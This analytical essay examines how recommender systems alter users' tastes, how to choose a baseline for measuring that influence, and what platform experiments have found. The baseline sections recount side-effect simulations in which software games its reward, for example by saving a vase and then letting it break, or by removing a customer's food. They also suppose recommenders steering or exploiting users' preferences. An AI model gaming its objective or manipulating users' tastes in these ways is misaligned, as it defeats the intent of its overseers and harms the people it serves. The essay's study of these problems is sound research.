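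Suppose a listener gets 0.5 units of enjoyment from each disco track. Her first hip-hop track gives her 0.2, and each one after that gives 0.05 more than the last, up to a maximum of 0.8. Her first ten hip-hop tracks average 0.425, so disco looks better in a trial of that length. After 13 tracks, her total enjoyment from hip-hop equals what she would have got from disco. Over fifty tracks, hip-hop gives her 36.1 units and disco 25, even if she never tires of disco. A recommender that compares the two genres only on the next track, or over ten tracks, will therefore keep her on disco.

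In Knight's model, she does get tired of it. Enjoyment of a style rises with familiarity, peaks and then falls, and a rest restores it. Knight studies two kinds of recommender. The first accounts for familiarity but measures results over too short a period, as in the example. The second treats engagement as a sign of fixed quality and ignores the effect of its own past recommendations. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the second kind eventually stops exploring. It may alternate between a good item that it has played until the user is sick of it and a poor item that it plays just often enough to confirm that the item is poor. It never detects that a rest would make the good item enjoyable again.

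Knight calls the result a self-confirming equilibrium. The recommender's predictions are accurate as long as it keeps behaving in the same way, so nothing in its own data would lead it to change. Errors can break the pattern, because a poor prediction that occasionally puts on a hip-hop track gives the listener some of the exposure she needs and a break from disco. In 1,000 simulated trials that Knight ran to check his mathematical results, moderate error improved users' long-run enjoyment. Too much error made things worse, because the recommender lost useful information about what people like.

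The model does not show that random errors are the best remedy, and Salvador (2026) points out in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that a platform could introduce variety deliberately. The model also contains no data from real users, and it assumes that tastes form and go stale over years, whereas experiments like those with the piano notes last less than half an hour. It is most useful here as an example of a recommender affecting a user's tastes by keeping them as they are. Comparing her tastes before and after would not reveal this effect, because what she loses is a taste she would have acquired under a different policy.

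### When the exposure stops

Some acquired tastes fade once the exposure ends. In psychology, hedonic adaptation is people's tendency to return to a baseline after a temporary change. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models this tendency, representing a user's opinion, or taste for a genre, as a number between −1 and 1. After each click, the new value is a weighted average of the user's original value, her current value and the value of the content. When she doesn't click, the average leaves out the content, so her value moves back towards the original.

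Suppose a user's taste starts at 0 and the recommender always offers content at 1. Each time she clicks, her new taste is a weighted average of her original taste (0.2), her current taste (0.2) and the content (0.6). If we ignore the influence of friends, which the full model includes, her taste settles at 0.75 if she clicks every time. If she then stops clicking, the distance from her starting point halves at each step, so her taste is about 0.02 after five steps. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh use the model to show that users who click less whenever they notice a large change can limit how far their tastes drift.

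Acquired skill should last much longer. Someone who has learned to follow a chess game can still follow one after a month without chess videos, and will probably still enjoy it. Withdrawing exposure, as in the earlier experiment with cooking videos, can therefore help distinguish a skill from a taste that needs constant exposure.

How long a taste lasts does not show whether the recommender acted legitimately in producing it. A summer hit forgotten by October did nobody any harm. A craving for frightening late-night clips might also disappear within weeks of deleting the app, but the person could still rightly complain about how the service created it. Lasting tastes are no easier to judge. Knight takes the idea of consumption capital, that past consumption makes further consumption more attractive, from Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 paper *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. The idea applies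 equally to someone who took up chess through recommended videos and someone who took up gambling the same way.

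## What should a user's changed tastes be compared with?

Tastes also change without a recommender, so to measure its effect, a user's current tastes should be compared with those she would have now if the service had treated her differently. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that anyone who claims a system influenced a person has to answer "relative to what?" An induced shift is the difference between her preferences under a recommender and the preferences she would have had under a stated alternative, called the baseline.

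Suppose a listener's liking for jazz, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.2 when she joined a music service and is 0.7 after a year with its recommender. Suppose we also know how much she would have liked jazz after a year under each of three other arrangements.

| Baseline | Liking for jazz under the baseline | Induced shift |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste when she joined | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Random slates | 0.4 | 0.3 |
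| A chronological feed | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Last year's recommender | 0.65 | 0.05 |

A critic could correctly say that her liking rose by 0.5 while she used the service, and the company could correctly reply that its latest update accounts for only 0.05. A researcher could have tested her taste when she joined, but the other three baselines are the tastes she would have had if those years had gone differently, which researchers can only estimate from other people or from a model.

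An average can hide a shift in people's preferences. If random slates would leave every listener's preference at 0.4, and the recommender moves half of them to 0.1 and the other half to 0.7, the average is 0.4 either way. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition of influence covers this case because it compares the probabilities of all the paths a person's preferences might take. Under that definition, a system can influence people without changing the average.

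### Her taste when she joined

The user's initial preferences are the simplest baseline because they require no guess about how those preferences might otherwise have changed. Carroll and colleagues include this baseline in their 2022 paper on induced shifts but call it "very crude". Using it means attributing every change to the recommender, including a seventeen-year-old's loss of interest in football.

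Researchers who study the side effects of AI systems, such as objects a robot breaks on its way to a goal, also have to choose a baseline. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) simulated a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant where a hungry customer eats any dish that reaches the end of the belt. The software earned a reward for reaching a certain square and lost reward whenever things differed from how they started. Under two of the three measures of difference they tried, it took the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it. A recommender that had to keep users close to their initial tastes would have a similar incentive to stop a teenager from outgrowing football.

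Comparing with a user's initial tastes also misses tastes that the recommender kept the user from developing, like the taste for hip-hop that Knight's disco listeners never acquired. If a listener's liking for jazz stays at 0.2 under the recommender but would have reached 0.4 with random slates, the induced shift is zero measured against her initial taste and −0.2 measured against random slates.

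It can also be unclear when the comparison should start. Carroll and colleagues point out that earlier policies have already influenced existing users and may have pushed some of them to extremes. Starting the comparison today would make those extremes the baseline. They therefore also try to estimate how a user's tastes would have developed if a different policy had chosen her recommendations from her first day on the platform.

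### Random slates in place of an ideal user

Carroll and colleagues wanted a baseline that allows people to change, so they asked what it would mean for preferences to change "naturally". Their ideal is an "omniscient" user with full control over how her own preferences develop. She can directly access and take in all the content, so she does not depend on a recommender's small, biased selection.

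Nobody can collect data from such a user, so the paper uses random slates as an approximation. Random slates don't respond to a listener's history or serve any goal, so the recommender cannot use them to steer her, though a listener who sees ten random tracks still knows nothing about most of the catalogue. They also give her a fairer sample of it than a service that keeps playing her one genre, which may steer her by convincing her that it has little else. The paper calls the changes in people's preferences under random slates "natural preference shifts" and suggests that they are roughly what would happen with no recommender at all.

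These shifts can be large. In the paper's simulation, a group of users started with similar tastes. Under random slates, their tastes stayed fairly spread out but drifted in one direction, while both the myopic and the long-horizon recommender pushed them in the opposite direction. The simulated users adapted their tastes partly to what they expected the service to offer, which under random slates means adapting to the catalogue.

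### Where random slates fall short of the ideal

Suppose one track in 10,000 is Ethiopian jazz and a listener sees ten random tracks a day. Her chance of coming across at least one in a year is about 31 per cent. If a good recommender introduces her to the genre in the first week and she loves it, her new taste counts as a deviation from the random baseline. Yet the omniscient user would have known about Ethiopian jazz from the start, so the recommender has brought her closer to the ideal that the baseline is meant to approximate. This is a serious weakness, because the main purpose of a recommender is to help people find things they would not have come across by chance.

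The results also depend on the pool of content used for the random slates. Carroll and colleagues match the mix of content in the catalogue, so a genre with many tracks appears often. But past recommendations influenced which musicians found an audience and kept recording, so even a random sample of the current catalogue partly reflects how earlier systems ranked music.

*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news recommender, draws its baseline at random from an even narrower pool, the articles recommended to at least one user that day. Because the baseline excludes articles that the recommender showed to nobody, the comparison can reveal differences between readers but not what the recommender withheld from all of them. The audit acknowledges that the pool is not the full set of news articles and does not present its comparisons as causal estimates.

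Random slates may also drive people away. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that random recommendations on Netflix would reduce engagement by 16 per cent and barely increase the variety of what people watch. The paper does not estimate how many subscribers would leave.

Listeners who quit can bias the comparison. Suppose a fifth of the listeners who get random slates quit, with an average liking for jazz of 0.2, and those who stay average 0.45. The whole group averages 0.4, but a service that tests only the remaining listeners gets 0.45 and estimates the induced shift at 0.25 instead of 0.3. The service could find and test the people who left, but by then their tastes would partly reflect whatever they had switched to, such as the radio or a rival app.

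### Doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues used a more general baseline in 2024, a policy that always takes an action with no effect. Under their definition, the system influences a person if her preferences, beliefs or emotions are likely to develop differently than they would under this inaction policy. People's evaluations can keep changing under inaction, whereas Kanwal and Tran describe inaction as leaving them unchanged. If a teenager would also grow out of football under the inaction policy, this change would not count as the system's influence.

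It is hard to decide what doing nothing would mean for a music app. The app could show a blank page, which amounts to no service, show a search box, which favours music the listener can already name, or keep playing the current album. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice and mention random slates as one attempt to approximate it. They still find the concept useful for theory, and argue that designers should be especially cautious about influence where inaction is hard to define.

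Kanwal and Tran object that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral, because every design makes some actions easier and others harder. That is true even of a search box, but a baseline can be useful without being neutral. We can compare a recommender with a search box to learn what influence the recommender adds, as long as we remember that the search box influences users too.

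An inaction baseline can also miss harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of software driving a car along a winding road. If the software did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill, so a comparison with inaction does not penalise the software for spilling the coffee. Similarly, suppose a video service plays the next episode by default. A recommender that offers another episode after midnight to someone who cannot resist it then looks harmless, because the default would have done the same.

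Another of their simulations shows a problem with comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the software had done nothing from the start. The software earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell off the end and broke. The vase would have broken without the software, so saving it counted as a lasting deviation. With most versions of the penalty, the software took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put it back to break. A recommender under a similar penalty might introduce the listener to jazz, benefit from her enthusiasm and then steer her back towards 0.4.

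Krakovna and colleagues favour comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, starting from the current situation. Each change then counts only once, when it happens. Because an action may have delayed effects, they also project both situations forward, assuming the software does nothing more. A music service could similarly compare each week's slates with a week of random slates, given the listener's current taste. But small effects are easy to miss this way. If the weekly effects simply add up, an induced shift of 0.3 over a year is only about 0.006 a week, so the service would have to keep a running total.

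### Feeds without personalisation

A chronological feed usually shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Carroll and colleagues (2024) say this may be the most common baseline in research on algorithmic amplification, the extent to which a platform's ranking gives some content more exposure. Such a feed is a realistic alternative, and its rule is easy to state.

That rule favours whoever posts most. If a user follows 50 accounts that post once a day and one that posts 50 times a day, half of her feed comes from that one account. She may also have found many of the accounts through the platform's suggestions, so the recommender may already have influenced the baseline. On a music service where people do not follow anyone, the designers have to decide what the feed should contain.

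Another possible baseline shows everyone the most popular items. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* uses three versions of it. One ranks articles by how often they appear in other users' recommendations on the same day, and the others rank them by clicks from the previous day or week. None of them adapts to the individual reader, but all of them depend on what the recommender showed people, since readers are more likely to click on articles they have seen. If the recommender promotes crime stories to everyone, crime stories will rank highly in the popularity baseline, and the comparison will understate the recommender's effect.

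### Last year's recommender

A company deciding whether to install an update has good reason to compare it with the current system, because the company already has plenty of data on how people respond to that system and the comparison shows what the update would change. But small changes can add up. If each year's recommender takes listeners 0.05 further than the previous one would have, the tenth update leaves them 0.5 beyond where the original would have, though no annual comparison shows more than 0.05.

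An older system makes a more revealing baseline. The Netflix study compares the current recommender with matrix factorisation, the form of collaborative filtering that Netflix relied on ten years earlier. It separates the effect of recommending a title to anyone from the extra effect of recommending it to the people who respond most strongly. Under the current system, this targeting matters seven times as much as simple exposure, whereas under the older method the two matter about equally. Better targeting may mean that more people discover things they like or that the system has become better at exploiting their weaknesses, and the engagement figures are consistent with both.

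An existing recommender may also have misjudged the user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) considers a system that underestimates someone's interest in celebrities and so shows her too little about them. A temporary campaign of celebrity content can then increase her engagement. If the system retrains on her responses, it may keep showing her more of it after the campaign ends. The current recommender is therefore a poor guide to what she would choose if she knew what was available. It also changes as it retrains, so a researcher who uses last year's recommender as a baseline has to say whether it would have kept retraining during the year.

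### Life without the platform

All of the feeds discussed so far leave the rest of the app in place. Kanwal and Tran distinguish what an algorithm does from how the system presents information and options, which its designers control. If autoplay and frequent notifications give a user a taste for very short videos, she may acquire it with random slates too, in which case comparing her tastes under the two feeds will show no induced shift. Comparing her tastes with those she would have had without the platform would include these effects.

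Such comparisons are feasible. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment that randomly removed some people's access to Facebook before the 2018 US election. But people who lose one service often turn to another. If a rival app would also have raised the listener's liking for jazz to 0.7, the induced shift from the first app is zero, even though either app could have changed her taste. If she would instead have spent her evenings in a jazz club and reached 0.8, the shift is −0.1.

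This baseline is useful for deciding whether someone should use a service at all. It is less helpful for judging the recommender, because the comparison also includes the effects of the interface, the time spent on the app and whatever the user would have done instead.

### Friends change too

What a recommender shows a listener's friends can also affect her tastes. Suppose she gets random slates while her friends keep the recommender. They become keen on jazz and send her records, and her liking for jazz reaches 0.4. If her friends also got random slates, they would send her fewer jazz records and her liking would reach only 0.3. Her induced shift is therefore 0.3 when the comparison randomizes only her slates, and 0.4 when it randomizes everyone's. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome.

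An ordinary experiment that assigns random slates to individuals estimates the direct effect of 0.3. It misses the further 0.1 that reaches the user through her friends, because they have the recommender whichever group she is in. A service could capture more of the effect by assigning whole groups of friends, or whole towns, to one system or the other, though it would still miss some because people have friends elsewhere. This design also leaves fewer independent units to compare. With a million users in 200 towns, an experiment that assigns towns has only 200 units.

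The question of what a user would like if she were shown random slates has no definite answer until we specify what everyone else sees, and for how long. If a recommender uses one person's behaviour to predict another's, her responses to random slates may change what it shows her friends. And if everyone had received random slates for ten years, different musicians would have succeeded and the catalogue itself would be different.

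### A reason to investigate

Carroll and colleagues reply to many of these objections that natural preference shifts are only one example of "safe shifts", changes they somewhat trust, and aren't meant to define which changes are good. If a policy moves people's preferences far from the safe shifts, the company should investigate before deploying it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete, so the method will sometimes count against harmless policies.

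This answers the Ethiopian jazz example well. An investigator could look at the unusual shift, find that the recommender had helped people discover music they love, and approve the policy. The false alarm would only create some unnecessary work. But if designers build the comparison into training as a penalty, the system loses reward for the shift whether or not anyone has investigated it.

The reply is less effective against harms that the baseline misses. If a catalogue is full of frightening clips and random slates would also make people crave them, a recommender that produces the same craving will show no deviation from the baseline. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues accept that the way preferences develop without the system's influence is not guaranteed to be "perfect". A small deviation therefore means only that the recommender's effect is close to that of the chosen alternative,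 which may itself be bad.

Using several baselines can help an investigator decide where to look for the cause of a shift. In the jazz example, the induced shift is 0.3 against random slates but only 0.05 against last year's recommender. Most of the shift would have happened without the latest update, so the investigator should examine what the two versions have in common, such as their training objective.

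## What have experiments with real users shown?

In a randomised experiment, the control group receives the baseline, so researchers can measure the baseline instead of modelling it. Random assignment rules out users growing up or the catalogue changing as explanations for a difference between the groups. The difference could still come from a change in users' tastes, a change in their beliefs or the algorithm having more accurate information about them. Which of these an experiment can tell apart depends on what the researchers varied, what they measured and whether they kept measuring afterwards.

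### Ratings that move towards the displayed number

Many services show a predicted rating next to each item. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, tested whether this number affects the user's own rating. In one experiment, people re-rated films while looking at predictions, some of which the researchers had deliberately set too high or too low. The new ratings tended to move towards the prediction, whether or not it was accurate. Joseph Konstan, one of the researchers, says in Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad* that a deceptive system can gain some influence in the short term but loses trust in the long term.

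Suppose someone gave a film three stars last year and, without watching it again, gives it three and a half today after seeing a predicted rating of four. She has probably not come to enjoy it more. She may have been unsure between three and four and been swayed by the prediction, in which case only her rating has changed. Or she may have treated the prediction as evidence about the film, reasoning that if people with similar tastes gave it four stars, perhaps she was just tired when she saw it.

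In two of the three laboratory experiments in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), participants rated a television programme immediately after watching it, which reduced the role of memory. Their ratings still shifted towards the system's rating. The size of the shift depended on how reliable they thought the system was, which suggests that they partly treated its rating as information.

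That paper's title is a question about preferences, but in a later paper, *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, the same researchers describe the effect as a distortion of self-reported ratings that gives the system an inaccurate view of what users like. This description assumes that users' underlying preferences stayed the same while their ratings became less accurate. The researchers also note that recommendations influence economic behaviour, so the effect is not confined to rating scales. But that could happen without a change in taste, because people will pay more for something they believe to be better. To detect a change in taste, the researchers would have to return weeks later and see whether participants chose another episode over something else when no rating was displayed.

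### Preferences that outlast a shopping assistant

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Double Agents* describes an electronic recommendation agent as software that asks shoppers which product attributes matter to them and then returns a sorted list of products. In 2003 the marketing researchers Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray reported an experiment in which such an agent included some attributes and left out others. The included attributes became more prominent in people's purchase decisions, and the effect could persist in later choices made without the agent.

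Suppose a shopping agent for tents asks about weight but never about durability. Its users will buy lighter tents because those are at the top of the list. But they also choose a lighter tent from an ordinary shelf afterwards, which the order of the list cannot explain. They may now care more about weight, or they may have inferred that weight is important in a tent because a seemingly expert program asked about it.

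For someone who has never bought a tent, drawing a conclusion about tents differs little from coming to care about weight, since she probably had no settled view before. Researchers could still test for an inference by telling half of the shoppers that the attributes the agent asked about had been picked at random. If the later preference for light tents disappeared in that half, the shoppers had been drawing a conclusion about tents. If it remained, the questions had probably made them care about weight.

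### Beliefs about unseen films

Acceptance rates could not separate taste from belief in the cooking example, but researchers can also ask people what they expect. The economist Guy Aridor and colleagues did this in an experiment on the film-recommendation site MovieLens, described in *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022). A belief here means a user's opinion of something she has not yet consumed, the definition used in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024).

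Recommending a film draws a user's attention to it and also tells her that she would probably like it. To separate these effects, the researchers randomly assigned individual films to different treatments for each user. They recommended some films and drew her attention to others only by asking how much she thought she would like them. If attention were all that mattered, she should be equally likely to watch films from either set.

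Aridor and colleagues found that the information had the stronger influence. Recommendations changed what users expected of a film, and those expectations predicted what they later watched. The effect was greatest among less experienced users, which fits learning well because they have more to find out.

At least on MovieLens, much of a recommender's effect on behaviour seems to come from changing what users believe. The experiment is weaker evidence that tastes stayed the same, because comparing films for the same user can hide a change of taste. Suppose a few recommended films noirs give a user a taste for the genre. Her chance of watching the recommended ones rises from 5 to 9 per cent, and her chance of watching other films noirs rises from 5 to 7 per cent. Comparing the two sets gives an effect of 2 percentage points, which leaves out the effect of the new taste because it raised both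 chances. Detecting that taste would require comparing her with users to whom the site had recommended no films noirs.

### Two weeks of personalised podcasts

For two weeks in spring 2019, Spotify tested two ways of suggesting podcasts to 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For about half of them, a neural network chose the row's ten podcasts based on their music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their gender, age group and country.

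*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) found that the personalised row increased podcast streams per person by 29 per cent, from about 0.077 to 0.099. The increase came from people who would otherwise have played no podcasts. People who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

Individual listening also became less varied. Holtz and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which is 0 for someone who plays only comedy and about 0.69 for someone who divides her listening equally between comedy and true crime. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5 per cent lower with the personalised row. The groups being compared differ somewhat, because the personalised row drew in some people who would not have listened otherwise. But the researchers also estimate that entropy fell by 0.07 among those who would have listened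 either way. Listeners' choices also became more different from one another's.

All of this could happen without any change in taste, because the personalised row matched people better than the popular one, and people play more of what suits them. Spotify had also fixed each person's ten suggestions in advance, so the difference between the groups did not come from the row adapting to their responses.

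Streams from other parts of the app, such as the search page and the user's library, rose by about 10 per cent, though the experiment changed nothing there. Holtz and colleagues conclude that personalised recommendations may be able to affect preferences. But listeners who follow a show from the suggested row can play the next episode from their library, so the extra streams may mean only that they had found shows they liked.

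Holtz and colleagues followed both groups until mid-July and found that the differences shrank quickly after the experiment, in some cases to nothing, which also counts against a lasting change. The differences shrank for searches and libraries as well as the home screen. In an appendix, they write that short exposure does not seem to affect long-term listening by changing what people seek out for themselves, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier suggestion about preferences.

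Spotify removed the row when the experiment ended, but brought it back in late May, in a less prominent place, with personalised suggestions for everyone. The control group could then catch up, so the gap might have closed even if the first group had kept their new tastes. The early weeks of May are more informative because neither group had the row.

The exposure was also too limited to show much about acquired tastes. The row disappeared as soon as someone played or followed any podcast, so people who responded to its personalised suggestions stopped getting them. Knight's disco listener had to hear 13 hip-hop tracks before trying the genre proved worthwhile, but a similar experiment would have stopped suggesting hip-hop after she played one.

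### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

One of China's largest short-video platforms produced a much longer-lasting effect with a smaller change. For a week in spring 2022, it promoted videos in which 28 celebrities reminded viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. The platform made a random tenth of users more likely to see these videos between 1 and 5 a.m., and stopped the promotion for each user once one had appeared in their feed. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Shilei Luo, Song Yao and Dennis Zhang compare 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group.

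During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the treated group, and total use was 2.2 per cent higher. The difference in total use lasted about six weeks after the campaign. Late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week.

Only 18.5 per cent of the treated group received a reminder video, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group. If the campaign worked only by showing people these videos, which lasted less than half a minute, it raised late-night use by about 93 per cent among those who saw one because of the campaign. Luo, Yao and Zhang call the effects unusually large for such a small intervention and argue that the algorithm amplified them. In their view, the algorithm had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and corrected this when they responded to the reminders, so the lasting effect came from the system's learning.

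The best support for this account comes from a comparison of 38 categories of video. Before the campaign, some categories were especially common in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content. These categories tended to gain a larger share of the treated group's feeds, while books, cars and several others lost share, and the changes lasted through the eight weeks of follow-up. Users also became more likely to play what the feed offered them, but this increase was spread across categories. If the clips had only advertised celebrity content, the increase should have been greatest for related videos. Users' viewing of live streams, which the short-video feed does not control, didn't change, so they had probably not grown fonder of the platform in general, though Luo, Yao and Zhang accept that they cannot fully rule this out.

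Some of their results fit the account less well. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity videos in the treated group's feeds was only 0.6 per cent higher than in the control group's, whereas the share of gaming videos was 3.9 per cent higher. This is odd, because a clip of an actor should reveal more about someone's interest in actors than about their interest in games. The account also predicts the largest changes among people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimated changes are larger for these people, but the differences from other users are not statistically significant.

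A change in the users' habits could also explain part of the pattern. The platform's ranking takes the time of day into account, so if the campaign got people into the habit of staying up later, an unchanged algorithm might show them more gaming videos because those do well late at night. The comparison of categories uses daily totals, so it does not distinguish this from a change in the algorithm.

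The platform could test these explanations by showing some treated users the same clips but leaving their responses to the reminders out of the data used to retrain the algorithm. If these users' late-night use remained high after the campaign, the lasting change would be in the users, but if it returned to normal, Luo, Yao and Zhang would be right. Even then, a campaign meant to help people sleep would have led the algorithm to keep them awake, and more viewing is poor evidence that they were pleased about it.

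### Switching a political feed on and off

The largest recent experiments with follow-up surveys concern politics. They measure people's opinions and the accounts they follow, rather than their tastes. Opinions and tastes can change independently. For example, someone can come to enjoy angry political videos while her opinions stay the same.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a video site they built to resemble YouTube. They varied whether the recommended videos were politically balanced or slanted, then surveyed participants about the issues. The slanted recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on opinions in the short term, though they did affect what people watched. This makes it less likely that a single session can send many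 viewers down a political "rabbit hole". But participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, whereas Russell's accusation concerns hundreds of small nudges a day over a long period.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied people's own feeds over several weeks. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X, formerly Twitter, to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Some users therefore switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, and others switched the opposite way. They compared each group with users who had started on the same feed and kept it.

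Switching on X's algorithm increased users' engagement and moved their political opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news outlets. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* adds that switching it on did not change which party people said they identified with, perhaps because such identities take longer to change.

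Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and those who switched it off kept following them, so the activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed. This supports the earlier concern about using chronological feeds as a baseline.

Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that switching the algorithm on shifted opinions but "switching it off did not reverse them". These two results come from different groups of people. Those who switched the algorithm off had been using it before the experiment began, for reasons of their own. They might differ from the people who preferred a chronological feed, and nobody had measured their opinions before they first used the algorithm.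 It is therefore reasonable to infer from the two groups that the algorithm's effects persist, but the experiment did not observe this in anyone.

If the effects do persist, a user's opinions may have changed permanently, or the accounts she now follows may keep renewing them. Researchers could test this by switching the algorithm on for a group of users with chronological feeds, switching it off after two months, and restoring the original list of followed accounts for a random half of the group. If opinions returned to their earlier state only in that half, the changed list was maintaining the shift in opinion.

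The result helps explain earlier findings. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that previous large experiments, including a collaboration with Meta, found little change in political attitudes when people switched to a chronological feed. These studies could not show whether the algorithm had already influenced people before they joined the studies, though some commentators took the findings as evidence that algorithms have little influence. The X experiment suggests that switching the algorithm on can have a real effect even if studies detect none when it is switched off.

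The feature of a feed that researchers change also matters. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain on another X experiment, run during the 2024 US election, suggested that adjusting ideological exposure often does little, whereas targeting hostility between parties has a measurable effect. The YouTube result fits this suggestion better than the X result does. The expert also warned against generalising from the election experiment, because it measured only short-term effects at the most heated point of a campaign.

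### Long exposure, withdrawal and the user's own verdict

Critics of recommenders mostly worry about effects over years, but these experiments altered recommendations for a few weeks at most. The podcast and sleep-reminder experiments followed people for two months or more afterwards, but tracked behaviour while the platforms' recommendations continued to change. None of the experiments combines long exposure, a withdrawal period without other changes to recommendations, and users' own judgement of how they have changed.

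A video service could combine the tests described earlier into one experiment. For a year, it would give half of its new users the usual feed and the other half random slates. It would then clear everyone's subscriptions and give them all random slates for three months. At the start, after a year and at the end, everyone would respond to randomly drawn test videos and say how good they expected each one to be. If the two groups still differed in acceptance after the three months, that would point to a lasting taste, a skill or a belief, and the stated expectations would help to identify beliefs.

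The service would not need many people. With about 1,600 in each group, and counting only one response per person, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between accepting 50 and 55 per cent of test videos, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If a third of them left during the year, it would have to start with about 2,400 in each group. Because people leaving can bias the comparison, the service could pay them to stay, or at least to take the final test.

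It would also show each user how her responses had changed and ask whether she was glad of the change. This takes little work to add, but her answer has to be interpreted carefully. Someone who has come to love true crime will judge the change partly by her new taste, and may approve of it for that reason alone. The service should therefore also ask each user on the first day which changes she would welcome.

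## What can be inferred from platform records and audits?

A year-long experiment of this kind needs the platform's cooperation, which most outside researchers don't have. They can analyse public records such as ratings, simulate a recommender's users, or send automated accounts to use the service. The simplest way to use records is to count the page views that come from clicks on recommendations. According to *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015), recommenders account for roughly 10 to 30 per cent of a site's activity and revenue by this method, which is probably an overestimate. Someone shopping on Amazon for winter gloves may click on a recommended hat, but if she needed a hat she might have searched for one anyway. Even an accurate count of the page views a recommender caused would not show whether it had changed what users want.

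### The effort of leaving a category

A reader who has gone off thrillers may have to turn down a lot of them before a recommender stops treating her as a thriller fan. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, proposed a measure of this effort called Barrier-to-Exit. They calculate it from ratings in three steps:

1. For each period and category, multiply each of the user's ratings by the item's relevance to the category, from 0 to 1, and add up the results. The total is her "revealed preference" for the category in that period.
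2. Set an upper and a lower threshold, two standard deviations above and below the average of her recent totals. Then average each threshold across all categories.
3. Find a period when her total was above the upper threshold and a later one when it was below the lower threshold. The barrier is the sum of her totals in between.

Suppose the thresholds for our reader stay at 12 and 2 for a year.

| Quarter | Stars × relevance to thrillers | Total |
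|---|---|---|
| Spring | 5 × 1, 5 × 1, 4 × 1 | 14 |
| Summer | 4 × 1, 4 × 1 | 8 |
| Autumn | 4 × 1, 4 × 0.5 | 6 |
| Winter | 4 × 0.25 | 1 |

She starts above the upper threshold in spring and ends below the lower one in winter, so her barrier is 8 + 6 = 14. (Rakova and Chowdhury's own formula also adds the first and last periods, which would make it 29.) Two more quarters like autumn before the final drop would raise her barrier from 14 to 26.

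The totals mix how much a reader likes a category with how many books she rates. A reader who hated ten thrillers and gave each one star has a total of 10, the same as a reader who loved two and gave each five stars, so they appear equally keen on thrillers.

More seriously, the calculation uses no information about recommendations. Rakova and Chowdhury tried it on a user of MovieLens, which does not publish the lists of films it recommends. If our reader had borrowed the same books from a village library and given them the same ratings, her barrier would still be 14. A high barrier may therefore mean that the recommender kept recommending thrillers or that she lost interest in them slowly. Rakova and Chowdhury acknowledge that a full analysis would require playing out alternative histories.

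The EU's Digital Services Act allows vetted researchers to request data from the largest platforms, which could include what each user was shown. A researcher could then check whether the platform kept recommending thrillers after the reader's ratings of them fell. But the same log can fit several explanations, so it wouldn't show whether the recommendations had sustained the reader's taste for them.

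### Twenty years of Amazon book ratings

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) used Barrier-to-Exit to test Shoshana Zuboff's argument that companies that profit from predicting behaviour will eventually try to shape it. If she is right, Amazon's customers should have found it harder to change their preferences as its recommender improved. Rystrøm analysed book ratings from 1998 to 2018, keeping only people with more than 20 ratings. Just over 50,000 of them had changed their preferences according to the measure. The data did not include relevance scores, so he estimated them from how often categories appeared together on the same book.

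Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by about 1.8 per cent a year, after adjusting for differences between people and categories and for how many ratings each person made during the change. This compounds to about 43 per cent over 20 years (1.018²⁰ ≈ 1.43). The estimate stayed the same when he removed the categories that fitted the model badly.

Rystrøm writes that the study does not provide a "smoking gun". People who review that many books are unusual, and Amazon's recommender probably relies more on purchases and browsing than on ratings. The data also include few observations from the early years. Most people contributed only one measurement, so the trend mainly compares different people in different years and could partly reflect a change in who reviews books.

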